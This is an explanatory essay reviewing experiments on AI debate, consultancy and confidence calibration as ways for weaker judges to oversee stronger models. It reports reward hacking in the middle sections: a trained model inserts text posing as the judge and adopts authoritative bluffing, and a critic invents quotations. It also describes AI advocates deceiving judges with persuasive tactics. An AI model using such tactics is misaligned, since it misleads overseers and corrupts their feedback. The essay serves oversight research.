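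In a debate, the judge hears two advisors who cannot both be right. Someone who relies on the confidence heuristic would follow the more confident one, but if both sound equally sure, the heuristic doesn't help. The judge then has to compare what they say or use another cue, such as which advisor writes more fluently or agrees with the judge's own opinion. An opponent can also supply facts that a lone advisor would leave out.

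### Arguments about a text the judge can read

An early test of debate, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit. It used questions about long stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Writers had argued for each answer and picked extracts from the story to support it. Professional freelancers then wrote a reply to each argument. They earned a bonus when a judge chose their side, and a larger one if their side was wrong.

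Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of an initial 32, had up to five minutes for each judgment. They could look at the story and the extracts, and on some questions they also saw the arguments and replies. With the arguments and replies, they answered 72.2 percent of questions correctly and 20.7 percent incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Without them, they answered 74.8 percent correctly and 17.5 percent incorrectly. The difference was not statistically significant. Under scoring rules that gave judges more reason to abstain if unsure, they answered about 13 percent of questions incorrectly with or without the arguments. An earlier study with a single round of arguments had also found no benefit.

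Even without arguments, these judges were right on 81 percent of the questions they chose to answer, so they did not depend on the advocates. Because both groups saw the extracts that the writers had picked, the comparison measures only what the debate's arguments added. The exchange stopped after one reply, so nobody had to defend that reply against a further objection.

### Stories only the advocates have read

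Later experiments hid the story from judges, so they had to rely on the advocates. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people, 12 of them from a university debating team, took turns as advocates and judges. The science-fiction stories averaged about 27,700 characters. An advocate could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted word-for-word quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. Consultants had twice these limits, which kept the amount of text per round equal. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. They started with almost no opinion, giving a first estimate between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of debates.

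The researchers used both human advocates and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer:

| Advocates | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The 10-point difference for human advocates was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the 2-point difference for GPT-4 was not. The researchers introduced consultancy several months after they began collecting debates, so the mix of participants and their experience differed between the two formats.

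The lone advisors' performance explains much of this pattern. Human consultants defending a false answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 defended the truth (74 percent) than when it defended a falsehood (87 percent). The researchers suggest that GPT-4's bad lies were easy to spot, whereas an honest consultant had no equally clear way to prove its honesty. An opponent adds little when the lone advisor lies this badly. This weakness is out of date, since the later models in Jones and colleagues' experiments usually persuaded people of false answers.

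Accuracy alone understates the harm done by a good liar. The judges also stated a probability for each answer, and the researchers scored them on it:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 for each extra round

A judge who answers "50 percent" and stops at once scores −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who is right 74 percent of the time scores −0.83 by always claiming to be 74 percent sure, but −1.18 by always claiming to be 95 percent sure, because the scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Judges of human consultants averaged −1.24, compared with −0.89 for judges of human debates. The consultancy judges were right three times in four, but their confident mistakes cancelled the benefit. Even without the penalty for extra rounds, which was at most about 0.2 points, they would have scored no better than if they had always answered "50 percent".

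In 52 percent of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges have difficulty asking for a passage they don't know exists. In mistaken debates, the most common problem was that the honest side overlooked good evidence (46 percent). In 25 percent, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in 8 percent of the mistakes under each protocol.

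Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with more persuasive AI advocates. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Unlike the judges, the advocates could read the story. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified ones. All transcripts had three rounds and at most 900 words.

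Twenty-one people made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88 percent of the time after debates between two advocates and 78 percent after consultancies with one. The difference was significant both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the advocates (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time, but they judged a separate set of questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate.

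In Khan and colleagues' study, debate worked even though the judges received no feedback after their training. The judges' confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. They were at least 75 percent confident in 65 percent of their judgments of finished debates, and 94 percent of those confident judgments were right.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

A lone advocate should become more dangerous if advocates become more persuasive. Suppose that better arguments lead the judge who accepted 90 percent of true answers and 50 percent of false ones to accept 98 and 80 percent instead. The judge's accuracy then falls from 70 to 59 percent. A judge who always believes the consultant is right only 50 percent of the time.

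In debate, both sides become more persuasive together, so the outcome depends on which side gains more. Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In their version,

chance that the judge picks the true answer = 1 / (1 + 10^(−advantage of the true side / 400))

The researchers held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different ways of selecting or revising arguments. More persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the truth. An advantage of 100 points gives the true side a 64 percent chance of winning, and one of 300 points gives it 85 percent. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, judges were more accurate if the debater was more persuasive, but more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

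The judges in these comparisons were language models, however, so the researchers also had people judge two weaker debaters from the tournament. People were less accurate than with the strongest debater, as expected, but their results with the two weaker ones were very similar, even though the model judges had rated those two far apart. People and models therefore seem to find different things persuasive. The evidence from human judges consists of these three debaters, tested on different questions, and the 2023 experiment, in which replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate from 78 to 84 percent and lowered it in consultancy from 80 to 74 percent. Both changes were in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant on its own.

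The more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations and invented fewer. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate, and when they removed the arguments and left only the quotations, model judges did better than with both. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81 percent said they relied mostly on quotations. In this setting, learning to persuade partly meant learning to find the right passage. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verified evidence, because without it the debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story.

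### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which, unlike an unread story, many people already have opinions. They screened 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed claims such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness." They gave an answer and a confidence level, spent three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advocates, and answered again. The advocates could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not see the sources.

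Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4 percent before and 60.0 after. The 10-point gap between the final figures was statistically significant overall (p < 0.01). The gap was 15 points for judges with mainstream views and 5 points for sceptics, where it was not significant.

Consultancy also raised judges' confidence in wrong answers more than debate did. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20 points on a 100-point scale after consultancy and by 10 after debate. Rahman and colleagues also scored judges' confidence with the squared-gap measure used earlier for the financial advisors. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. Consultancy worsened judges' score from 0.27 to 0.34, while debate improved it from 0.27 to 0.23.

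The two groups of judges were not equivalent. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judging by their first answers, the people picked started out knowing little more about the claims, but they may have read arguments more carefully, and they had already practised. Some of debate's advantage could come from these differences.

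Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each person only one debate or consultancy. Their 507 participants, in five conditions, answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments they were unlikely to know about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and then lost interest. Each participant chose between the two statements, heard from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The advocates had no hidden text and no verified quotations, and participants had agreed not to look anything up. In the supersonic debate, the side defending the false answer argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

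| Protocol | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value | Mean confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 | 58 to 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 | 57 to 73 |

The p-values are adjusted for the study's many comparisons, so 0.028 is stronger evidence than an unadjusted value of 0.028 would be. As in the COVID-19 experiment, the largest increase in confidence occurred where accuracy did not improve.

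But the debate group started 10 points lower, below chance, so it had more room to improve. A larger share of the consultancy group had a correct general view of the topic (48 of 80, compared with 47 of 92). The debate group's final accuracy was about 9 points higher, with a standard error of nearly 8, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Two further groups, of 127 and 105 people, went through the same debate stage before discussing the question with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points respectively, but neither increase was significant after correction. Across all three groups, 58 of 324 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 25 switched the other way. This overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it averages about 10 points, compared with 16 in the first group alone.

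In another condition, judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6 percent before the debate and 58.4 percent after it. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over to the second question, but 58.4 percent was not significantly better than guessing.

The counts published for both experiments also show where debate's advantage comes from. The next table separates judges by whether their first answer was right, and combines the three debate groups from the study by Carro and colleagues:

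| Experiment | Protocol | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 35% | 16% |

Debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did. Its whole advantage was that fewer judges gave up a right answer. This makes sense because someone in a debate always defends the judge's first answer, whereas a lone consultant may attack a right answer unopposed. But a debate also includes a defender when the first answer is wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, consultants arguing for the truth corrected 75 percent of judges' wrong first answers, while debate corrected only 45 percent. If judges could know that a lone consultant was honest, adding an opponent would make their answers worse.

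Research on advice-taking suggested that judges who already hold a view would resist an AI's correct arguments, but these results only partly support that. When a consultant contradicted a judge's first answer on COVID-19, the judge switched answers in 60 percent of sessions. Judges in ordinary advice experiments are harder to persuade, but their advisors seldom argue for three rounds as a consultant does.

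Judges who felt sure were more resistant to correction. Among judges whose first answer was wrong, debate corrected a third of those with confidence above 70 and 62 percent of those with confidence of 40 or below. In Carro and colleagues' main debate group, people whose general view of the topic was mistaken improved from 20 to 44 percent correct, so most were still wrong. The 2023 paper lists strong prior views among the things it did not test, and in 29 percent of the debates its judges got wrong, the dishonest side had exploited a judge's false intuition.

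### Pooling several judges

If a single judge is right only slightly more often than not, several judges can vote. When three judges each have a chance p of being right and err independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.58 this gives 62 percent, and for p = 0.45 it gives 43 percent. Voting therefore moves accuracy further from 50 percent, so it helps only if most judges are more likely to be right than wrong.

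After collecting individual answers, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Both increases had a p-value of 0.028. These figures are close to what the majority-vote formula gives when individual accuracy rises from 45 to 58 percent, so much of the groups' larger gain may be an arithmetic effect of combining votes.

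Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy in the human experiments, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups out of 72. Weighting can help when confident judgments are more likely to be correct, as they were after debates. Accuracy was 61 percent across all judgments and 74 percent among those made with confidence of at least 75. Khan and colleagues similarly raised accuracy in debate from 88 percent to between 95 and 98 percent by weighting the votes of up to six judges according to confidence.

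Voting cannot correct an error that the judges share. In the groups where most members held a mistaken general view, weighted voting was right 19 percent of the time before the debate and 44 percent after it. Judges who read the same transcript will also tend to make the same mistake if the honest side overlooked its best argument.

Judges became more confident but no more accurate after talking to each other. Groups of two to four people discussed the question for up to ten minutes after a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion with two AI models, one on each side, raised confidence by 5 points and accuracy by 3, but the accuracy gain was not significant.

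### What the designs have in common

The experiments differ in what the advocates knew, whether judges could rely on the quotations, and what the researchers compared debate with:

| Experiment | What only the advocates could see | Quotations verified | Debate compared with | Difference in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Nothing, but judges had limited time | Extracts from the text | Text and extracts without arguments | −3 points |
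| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advocates | The story | Yes | Consultancy | +10 points |
| The same, GPT-4 advocates | The story | Yes | Consultancy | −2 points |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | Yes | Consultancy | +10 points |
| Rahman and colleagues | The sources | No | Consultancy | +10 points |
| Carro and colleagues | No hidden text | No | Consultancy | +9 points |

Debate beat consultancy by about 10 points in four of the five comparisons, with or without hidden texts and verified quotations. The exception was the comparison where the lone advisor was a poor liar. Comparing debate with consultancy favors debate, though, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is far less reliable than most advisors people choose to consult. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* describes consultancy as a worst case of RLHF for this reason. Debate made no detectable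 difference compared with the stricter baseline of the same evidence without arguments.

With a lone consultant, judges' ability to tell true answers from false ones varied much more between experiments. By the formula for consultancy, judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment accepted true answers about 56 percentage points more often than false ones. The gap was about 48 points for the human consultants of 2023 and 21 points on COVID-19, where judges accepted 84 percent of true answers and 63 percent of false ones. There was no gap in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

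Carro and colleagues' consultancy results closely fit the earlier prediction that judges without feedback approve wrong systems about as readily as right ones, and the COVID-19 results partly fit it. Khan and colleagues' results do not, because their judges had no feedback during the test and still told true answers from false ones fairly well. The most likely reason is that the judges were given verified quotations, which they could trust whoever was speaking. This supports the other prediction, that justifications help when judges can check them.

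Khan and colleagues' judges had also been trained and selected, and they knew that a consultant might be defending a false answer. Chatbot users normally have no such warning, so they may do worse. None of these experiments varied how sure an advocate sounded while keeping its arguments the same, so they cannot show how much of a lone consultant's influence came from its tone.

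## Whether an opponent cancels the effect of style

Suppose one side in a debate uses a style that sways judges, such as heavy jargon, and the other side can reply. Does the judge reach the same verdict as they would have without the jargon?

An opponent could cancel the effect of style by exposing the trick, for instance by pointing out that "unrestricted access to the locus of the offence" just means the suspect was in the room. It could also copy the trick, so that the two effects offset each other. Exposure works only if the opponent spots the trick and the judge accepts the objection. Copying doesn't require either, but it works only if the style helps both sides equally.

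Suppose the side defending the true answer wins 70 percent of debates when both sides write plainly, which is odds of 7 to 3, and a style multiplies the odds of whoever uses it by 1.44. That is the effect Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) estimated for human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. The true side then wins this often:

| | False side writes plainly | False side uses the style |
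|---|---|---|
| True side writes plainly | 70% | 62% |
| True side uses the style | 77% | 70% |

A debater wins more often by using the style, whatever the opponent does. Training that rewards winning should therefore teach both sides to use it, which would bring accuracy back to 70 percent, the same as if neither did. Accuracy would stay lower if the style helped the debater arguing for a lie more than the one arguing for the truth.

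### The case for testing people

The original argument for debate relied on a judge that was an algorithm. Irving returned to the problem with Amanda Askell in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which argues that only experiments on people can show whether they judge well enough for debate to work. They describe debate as an amplifier of a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debaters have a reason to point out a bias if the judge will then drop it, but also to supply misleading evidence if the judge will accept it because it fits an existing belief. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell call this model an intuition, and they did not know which side of the threshold people would be on.

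They wanted experimenters to ask whether the winning strategy is honest, which is harder to establish than whether honest debaters usually win. Honest debaters may win only because their opponents are inexperienced liars, and practice would remove that advantage. In the 2023 experiment on hidden stories, for example, GPT-4 lied unconvincingly.

Language models could not yet debate in ordinary language in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters. In one of their informal trials, the debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science. Even the layperson who was present during the debate believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, and debaters can only undo influences they know about. In a second trial, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout.

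Irving and Askell also asked whether limiting debaters to certain styles would help. They suggested that people might be better at judging calm, factual exchanges than emotional ones, but acknowledged that the reverse could be true.

### Four detective stories

Liu and colleagues tested whether style still sways people when an opponent argues the other side. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a cocktail party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels dent the carpet, but Colonel Barrow also looks suspicious because his baggy suit has large pockets. For each story, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had thought that person guilty.

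Each side described the facts, made its argument and then rebutted the other side's, for a total of six turns. Neither side was allowed to invent evidence. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, but not the story, and decided who was guilty. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they were right.

In four of the 68 debates, both sides argued plainly. In the other 64, one side used one of four tactics in its argument and rebuttal. The researchers assigned each tactic equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect, so they could separate the effect of the tactic from the effect of being right.

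| Tactic | What the side did | Shift towards that side | Judges who identified the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its later turns around facts from its opening | 9.2 points | 32% |
| Fallacies | Relied on a fallacy, such as a straw man or false dilemma | 7.1 points | 24% |
| Jargon | Used legal or forensic terms that added no substance | 7.2 points | 28% |
| Length | Used many more words and one extra reason | 11.1 points | 35% |

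Participants chose the side that spoke first 67 percent of the time when it used a tactic and 50 percent of the time when its opponent did. Using a tactic therefore shifted choices towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, half of this gap (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single tactic had a statistically significant effect, as only about 75 people saw each one, and the data do not show that any tactic worked better than the others.

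The tactics didn't make participants less accurate on average, because they helped the right side as often as the wrong one. In Liu and colleagues' published counts, participants picked the culprit about 51 percent of the time in the plain debates and 52 percent in the debates that used the tactics. Both rates are close to guessing, so even the plain debates did little to help people find the truth.

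A nearly undecided judge is also the easiest to sway. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 88 percent of the time. If a tactic multiplied a side's odds of winning by 1.44 in every setting, and only the false side used it, their accuracy would fall to 84 percent. The detective stories may therefore make style look more dangerous than it would be in debates with stronger evidence.

### Judges who noticed

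Recognising a tactic only partly protected people from it. Of the 297 people who read a debate with a tactic in it, 30 percent correctly said which side seemed more biased, and 11 percent also picked the right tactic from a list. People who identified that side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But they were no better at finding the culprit (52 percent compared with 51), because a side that uses a tactic may still be right. People answered these questions after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

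In debates where the researchers had used no tactic, 49 percent of people still reported bias, only slightly fewer than the 55 percent who did in debates with one. People who were familiar with the particular tactic followed it as often as those who were not. The most confident participants were right less than half of the time.

Relying on physical evidence seemed to help people find the culprit in some stories. Among those who explained their verdict on the missing necklace, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. But relying on evidence didn't seem to protect people from style. In debates where one side used a style tactic, people who relied on physical evidence still chose that side 69 percent of the time (31 of 45). In one debate, the side arguing against the colonel used the length tactic, and a participant found its case "more persuasive"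 because of the colonel's large pockets.

### What the opponent could not do

The opponents in this experiment had no chance to expose a tactic. To keep everything else the same, Liu and colleagues wrote the plain debate first, then rewrote only the turns of the side using the tactic. They left the other side's turns unchanged, so that side rebutted the argument without mentioning the jargon or the fallacy. Irving and Askell had expected debaters to point out biases that might mislead the judge, but this design prevented that. It also prevented opponents from using the tactic themselves.

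Liu and colleagues' results support the claim that an opponent who ignores a tactic does not remove its effect. The study cannot show how much such an opponent weakens the effect, because no group of participants heard an advocate use the same tactics unopposed. The researchers' conclusion, that presentation can sway people even when the other side has the opportunity to respond, is broader than these results support.

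The researchers also screened the debates by having six language models judge every one. They showed participants a version with a tactic only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the tactic and none changed the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of jargon and fallacies that had already swayed at least one model, which are probably more effective than the average writer's. Training would select for success in a similar way, but the researchers told these debaters which tactics to use rather than training them.

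Expressed confidence was not one of the four tactics, so the prediction that people will approve the more confident of two equally accurate answers remains untested in debates. The length tactic also changed more than style, because the extra reason gave judges something new to consider.

### Speaking first and speaking last

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any tactic. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75 and 32 percent.

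Part of this difference may come from the stories. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the evidence pointed more clearly to the culprit in the first pair, people would have been more accurate there regardless of which side spoke first.

The screening results count somewhat against this explanation. In the four plain debates, participants chose the side that spoke first 71 percent of the time, while the six language models chose it in only 9 of their 24 verdicts. If that side had the stronger case, the models should have chosen it more often too. But six models is a very small sample, and people and models may respond to different evidence.

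In another experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 questions without a correct answer, most of them moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters spoke in turn, this judge also significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. That speaker could answer the opponent's latest argument and had the last word. When both sides write at the same time, neither has this advantage, and the researchers can show the judge both orders and average the results.

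A tactic may also be harder to counter when the side using it speaks second. In Liu and colleagues' debates, the side that spoke second won 29 percent of the time when both sides argued plainly and 50 percent when it used a tactic. The side that spoke first won 71 percent of the plain debates and 67 percent when it used a tactic, so the tactic doesn't seem to have helped it. Only 72 people read the plain debates, and this pattern could be due to chance.

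### What a model learns without an opponent

The evidence on whether training teaches debaters such tactics comes from model judges, which can give the thousands of verdicts that training requires. Earlier studies gave some reason for hope. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, let a model choose which answer to defend before a weaker model judge. Without an opponent, the model convinced the judge of wrong answers as easily as right ones. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting the wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting the right ones. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

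In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates about texts the judge could not see, and the judge became more accurate. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, right or wrong, so the experiment could not show whether the training improves the answers a model chooses itself.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human raters of RLHF. A model called "Alice" answered competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to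 measure accuracy.

Without an opponent, Alice learned to exploit the judge. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. She adopted authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. She also inserted text written as if by the judge or by a critic who had checked the solution. About 90 percent of her answers contained such text 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

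The researchers then added "Bob", a critic who read Alice's solution and replied before the judge voted. Bob received the share of the votes that Alice lost, so he gained by defeating her whether or not she was right. The researchers trained the same model in both roles. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. The judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before, and Alice stopped posing as the judge. Training on the true answers gave a peak of 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap.

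The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because on questions without known answers a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had begun to fall and training should stop. But when the researchers added Bob, the critic, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of the training examples then went to Alice's role. A model that learns more slowly should also take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so slower learning may explain part of the stability.

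When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two independent solutions and asked which was better, much as human raters do in RLHF, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when there was only one solution. Neither solution criticized the other.

### What the critic learns

Bob developed a style of his own. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a shorter article with the same title as the paper, that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs capped each critique at 50, 100 or 150 words. Even then, Bob used bold type and capitals, and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely later, because agreeing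 with Alice earned him no reward.

The 150-word cap is too short for explaining some errors. The researchers also imposed it from outside, after seeing what went wrong. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead players to exploit the judge unless somebody restricts them.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to tolerate lies from Bob, the critic. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth, and point out that users would see only Alice's first answer. On this view, it doesn't matter if Bob's style is manipulative, as long as it makes Alice give better answers. Bob's behaviour still concerns them, since a judge distracted by capital letters may miss a subtle error. One model also plays both roles, so the system that developers release would have been trained to write Bob's critiques.

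A weaker judge was more easily swayed, and its verdicts were much less reliable. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question.

Letting Alice answer Bob restored much of the lost accuracy, bringing her close to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. Like Bob, she used bold type, capitals and accusations against her opponent, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics. It looks more as if the matching styles cancelled out than as if Alice exposed Bob's, though her rebuttals may also have corrected his false quotations.

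An opponent who knows the truth may still have trouble convincing a judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained one version of Bob to say whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do this well. They rewarded another version only when the judge reached the right verdict, and it improved slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

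According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026) had a less encouraging result. It also trained a model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions before a weaker model judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy for the model, which led Wells and others to limit its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own critics also exploited the judge until they faced a word limit, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to. Both suggest that an opponent can improve a model's answers while misleading the judge about them.

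### Whether the judge checks the critic

A critic's objection, like any other justification, can be evidence or a cue. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied which it was for model judges, without training any of the models. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with a form of consultancy in which a single model defended its own answer rather than an assigned one.

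The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, a score that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally rose by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference.

The researchers found that debate worked only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the pairings where debate failed, neither condition held. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one of those judges checked the work 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent of the time with one. An opponent can therefore make a weak judge less careful, perhaps because the judge weighs the disagreement as testimony instead of testing it as a claim.

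Further rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in this experiment. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with those who saw the whole debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a rebuttal helped their weakened judge. But Elasky and colleagues had not trained their critics to win, and the critics' errors were mostly failures to object to wrong solutions. Rebuttals may become useful only after training has taught critics to bluff.

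*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by the same researchers and updated in June 2026, reports that debate beats consultancy when the judge is above a capability threshold. This resembles the threshold Irving and Askell guessed at, but the finding rests on a handful of pairings, and all the judges were language models.

### How far an opponent helps

The evidence shows that merely having an opponent does not cancel the effect of style on human judges. How much this matters depends on who uses the style. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19, people were right 70 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent after consultancy. If a tactic as strong as those in the detective stories helped only the false side, accuracy after debate would fall to about 62 percent, and debate would lose nearly all of its advantage over consultancy. If both sides used the tactic equally well,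 the advantage would remain. This estimate of the risk is rough because it applies an effect from one experiment to another. An opponent who was free to expose the tactic might do better, but no experiment here tested that on people.

There is direct evidence that an opponent can limit what a model learns in training when the judge is also a model. A critic stopped the model from winning approval by posing as the judge, and accuracy held up. This depended on a word limit and a judge able to follow the mathematics. Weaker judges needed a further reply from the other side, and some judges did not benefit from a critic.

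It is uncertain whether human judges would have the same effect on training. Some of the tricks that worked on Kenton and colleagues' judge, such as text written as if by the judge, would probably fail with people, but a model trained on human verdicts could learn to exploit other weaknesses. The detective debates suggest one difference between human and model judges, since people tended to side with whoever spoke first and the models did not.

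## Making stated confidence and justifications informative

An opponent only sometimes protects a judge from being swayed by an advisor's style. Developers can also change what they reward so that confident answers are more likely to be right than hesitant ones, or they can make answers easier for judges to check. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from tests on language models, and people have judged the results of only a few.

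### Scoring confidence against the truth

The squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which served earlier to compare two financial advisors, is known as the Brier score. Suppose an advisor has a chance p of being right and claims a confidence of q. Then

expected penalty = p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part of the result, p(1 − p), does not depend on what the advisor claims. The second part is zero if the advisor claims exactly p, and it grows as the claim moves away from p in either direction. An advisor with a 60 percent chance of being right therefore expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying "60 percent" and 0.40 for saying "100 percent".

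If the reward simply rises with confidence, the advisor does best by always claiming 100 percent. The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested had a similar bias, scoring answers higher when they came with high confidence scores, whether the answers were good or bad. Punishing mistakes doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If an advisor gains q points when right and loses q points when wrong, a 60 percent chance of being right gives an expected gain of 0.6q − 0.4q = 0.2q, which is still largest when q is 100 percent. Squaring the gap works because each further step of exaggeration adds a larger expected penalty than the one before.

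Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built the Brier score into reinforcement learning. Training on questions with known answers usually gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. The researchers subtracted the Brier penalty from this reward. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about a set of paragraphs, and often removed the paragraphs that it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets:

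| Test questions | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Similar to training | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Correctness and Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Telling that model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so changing the reward helped far more than the instruction did. The new reward barely reduced accuracy. But the model trained with it still had a large calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

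### How a model can game the score

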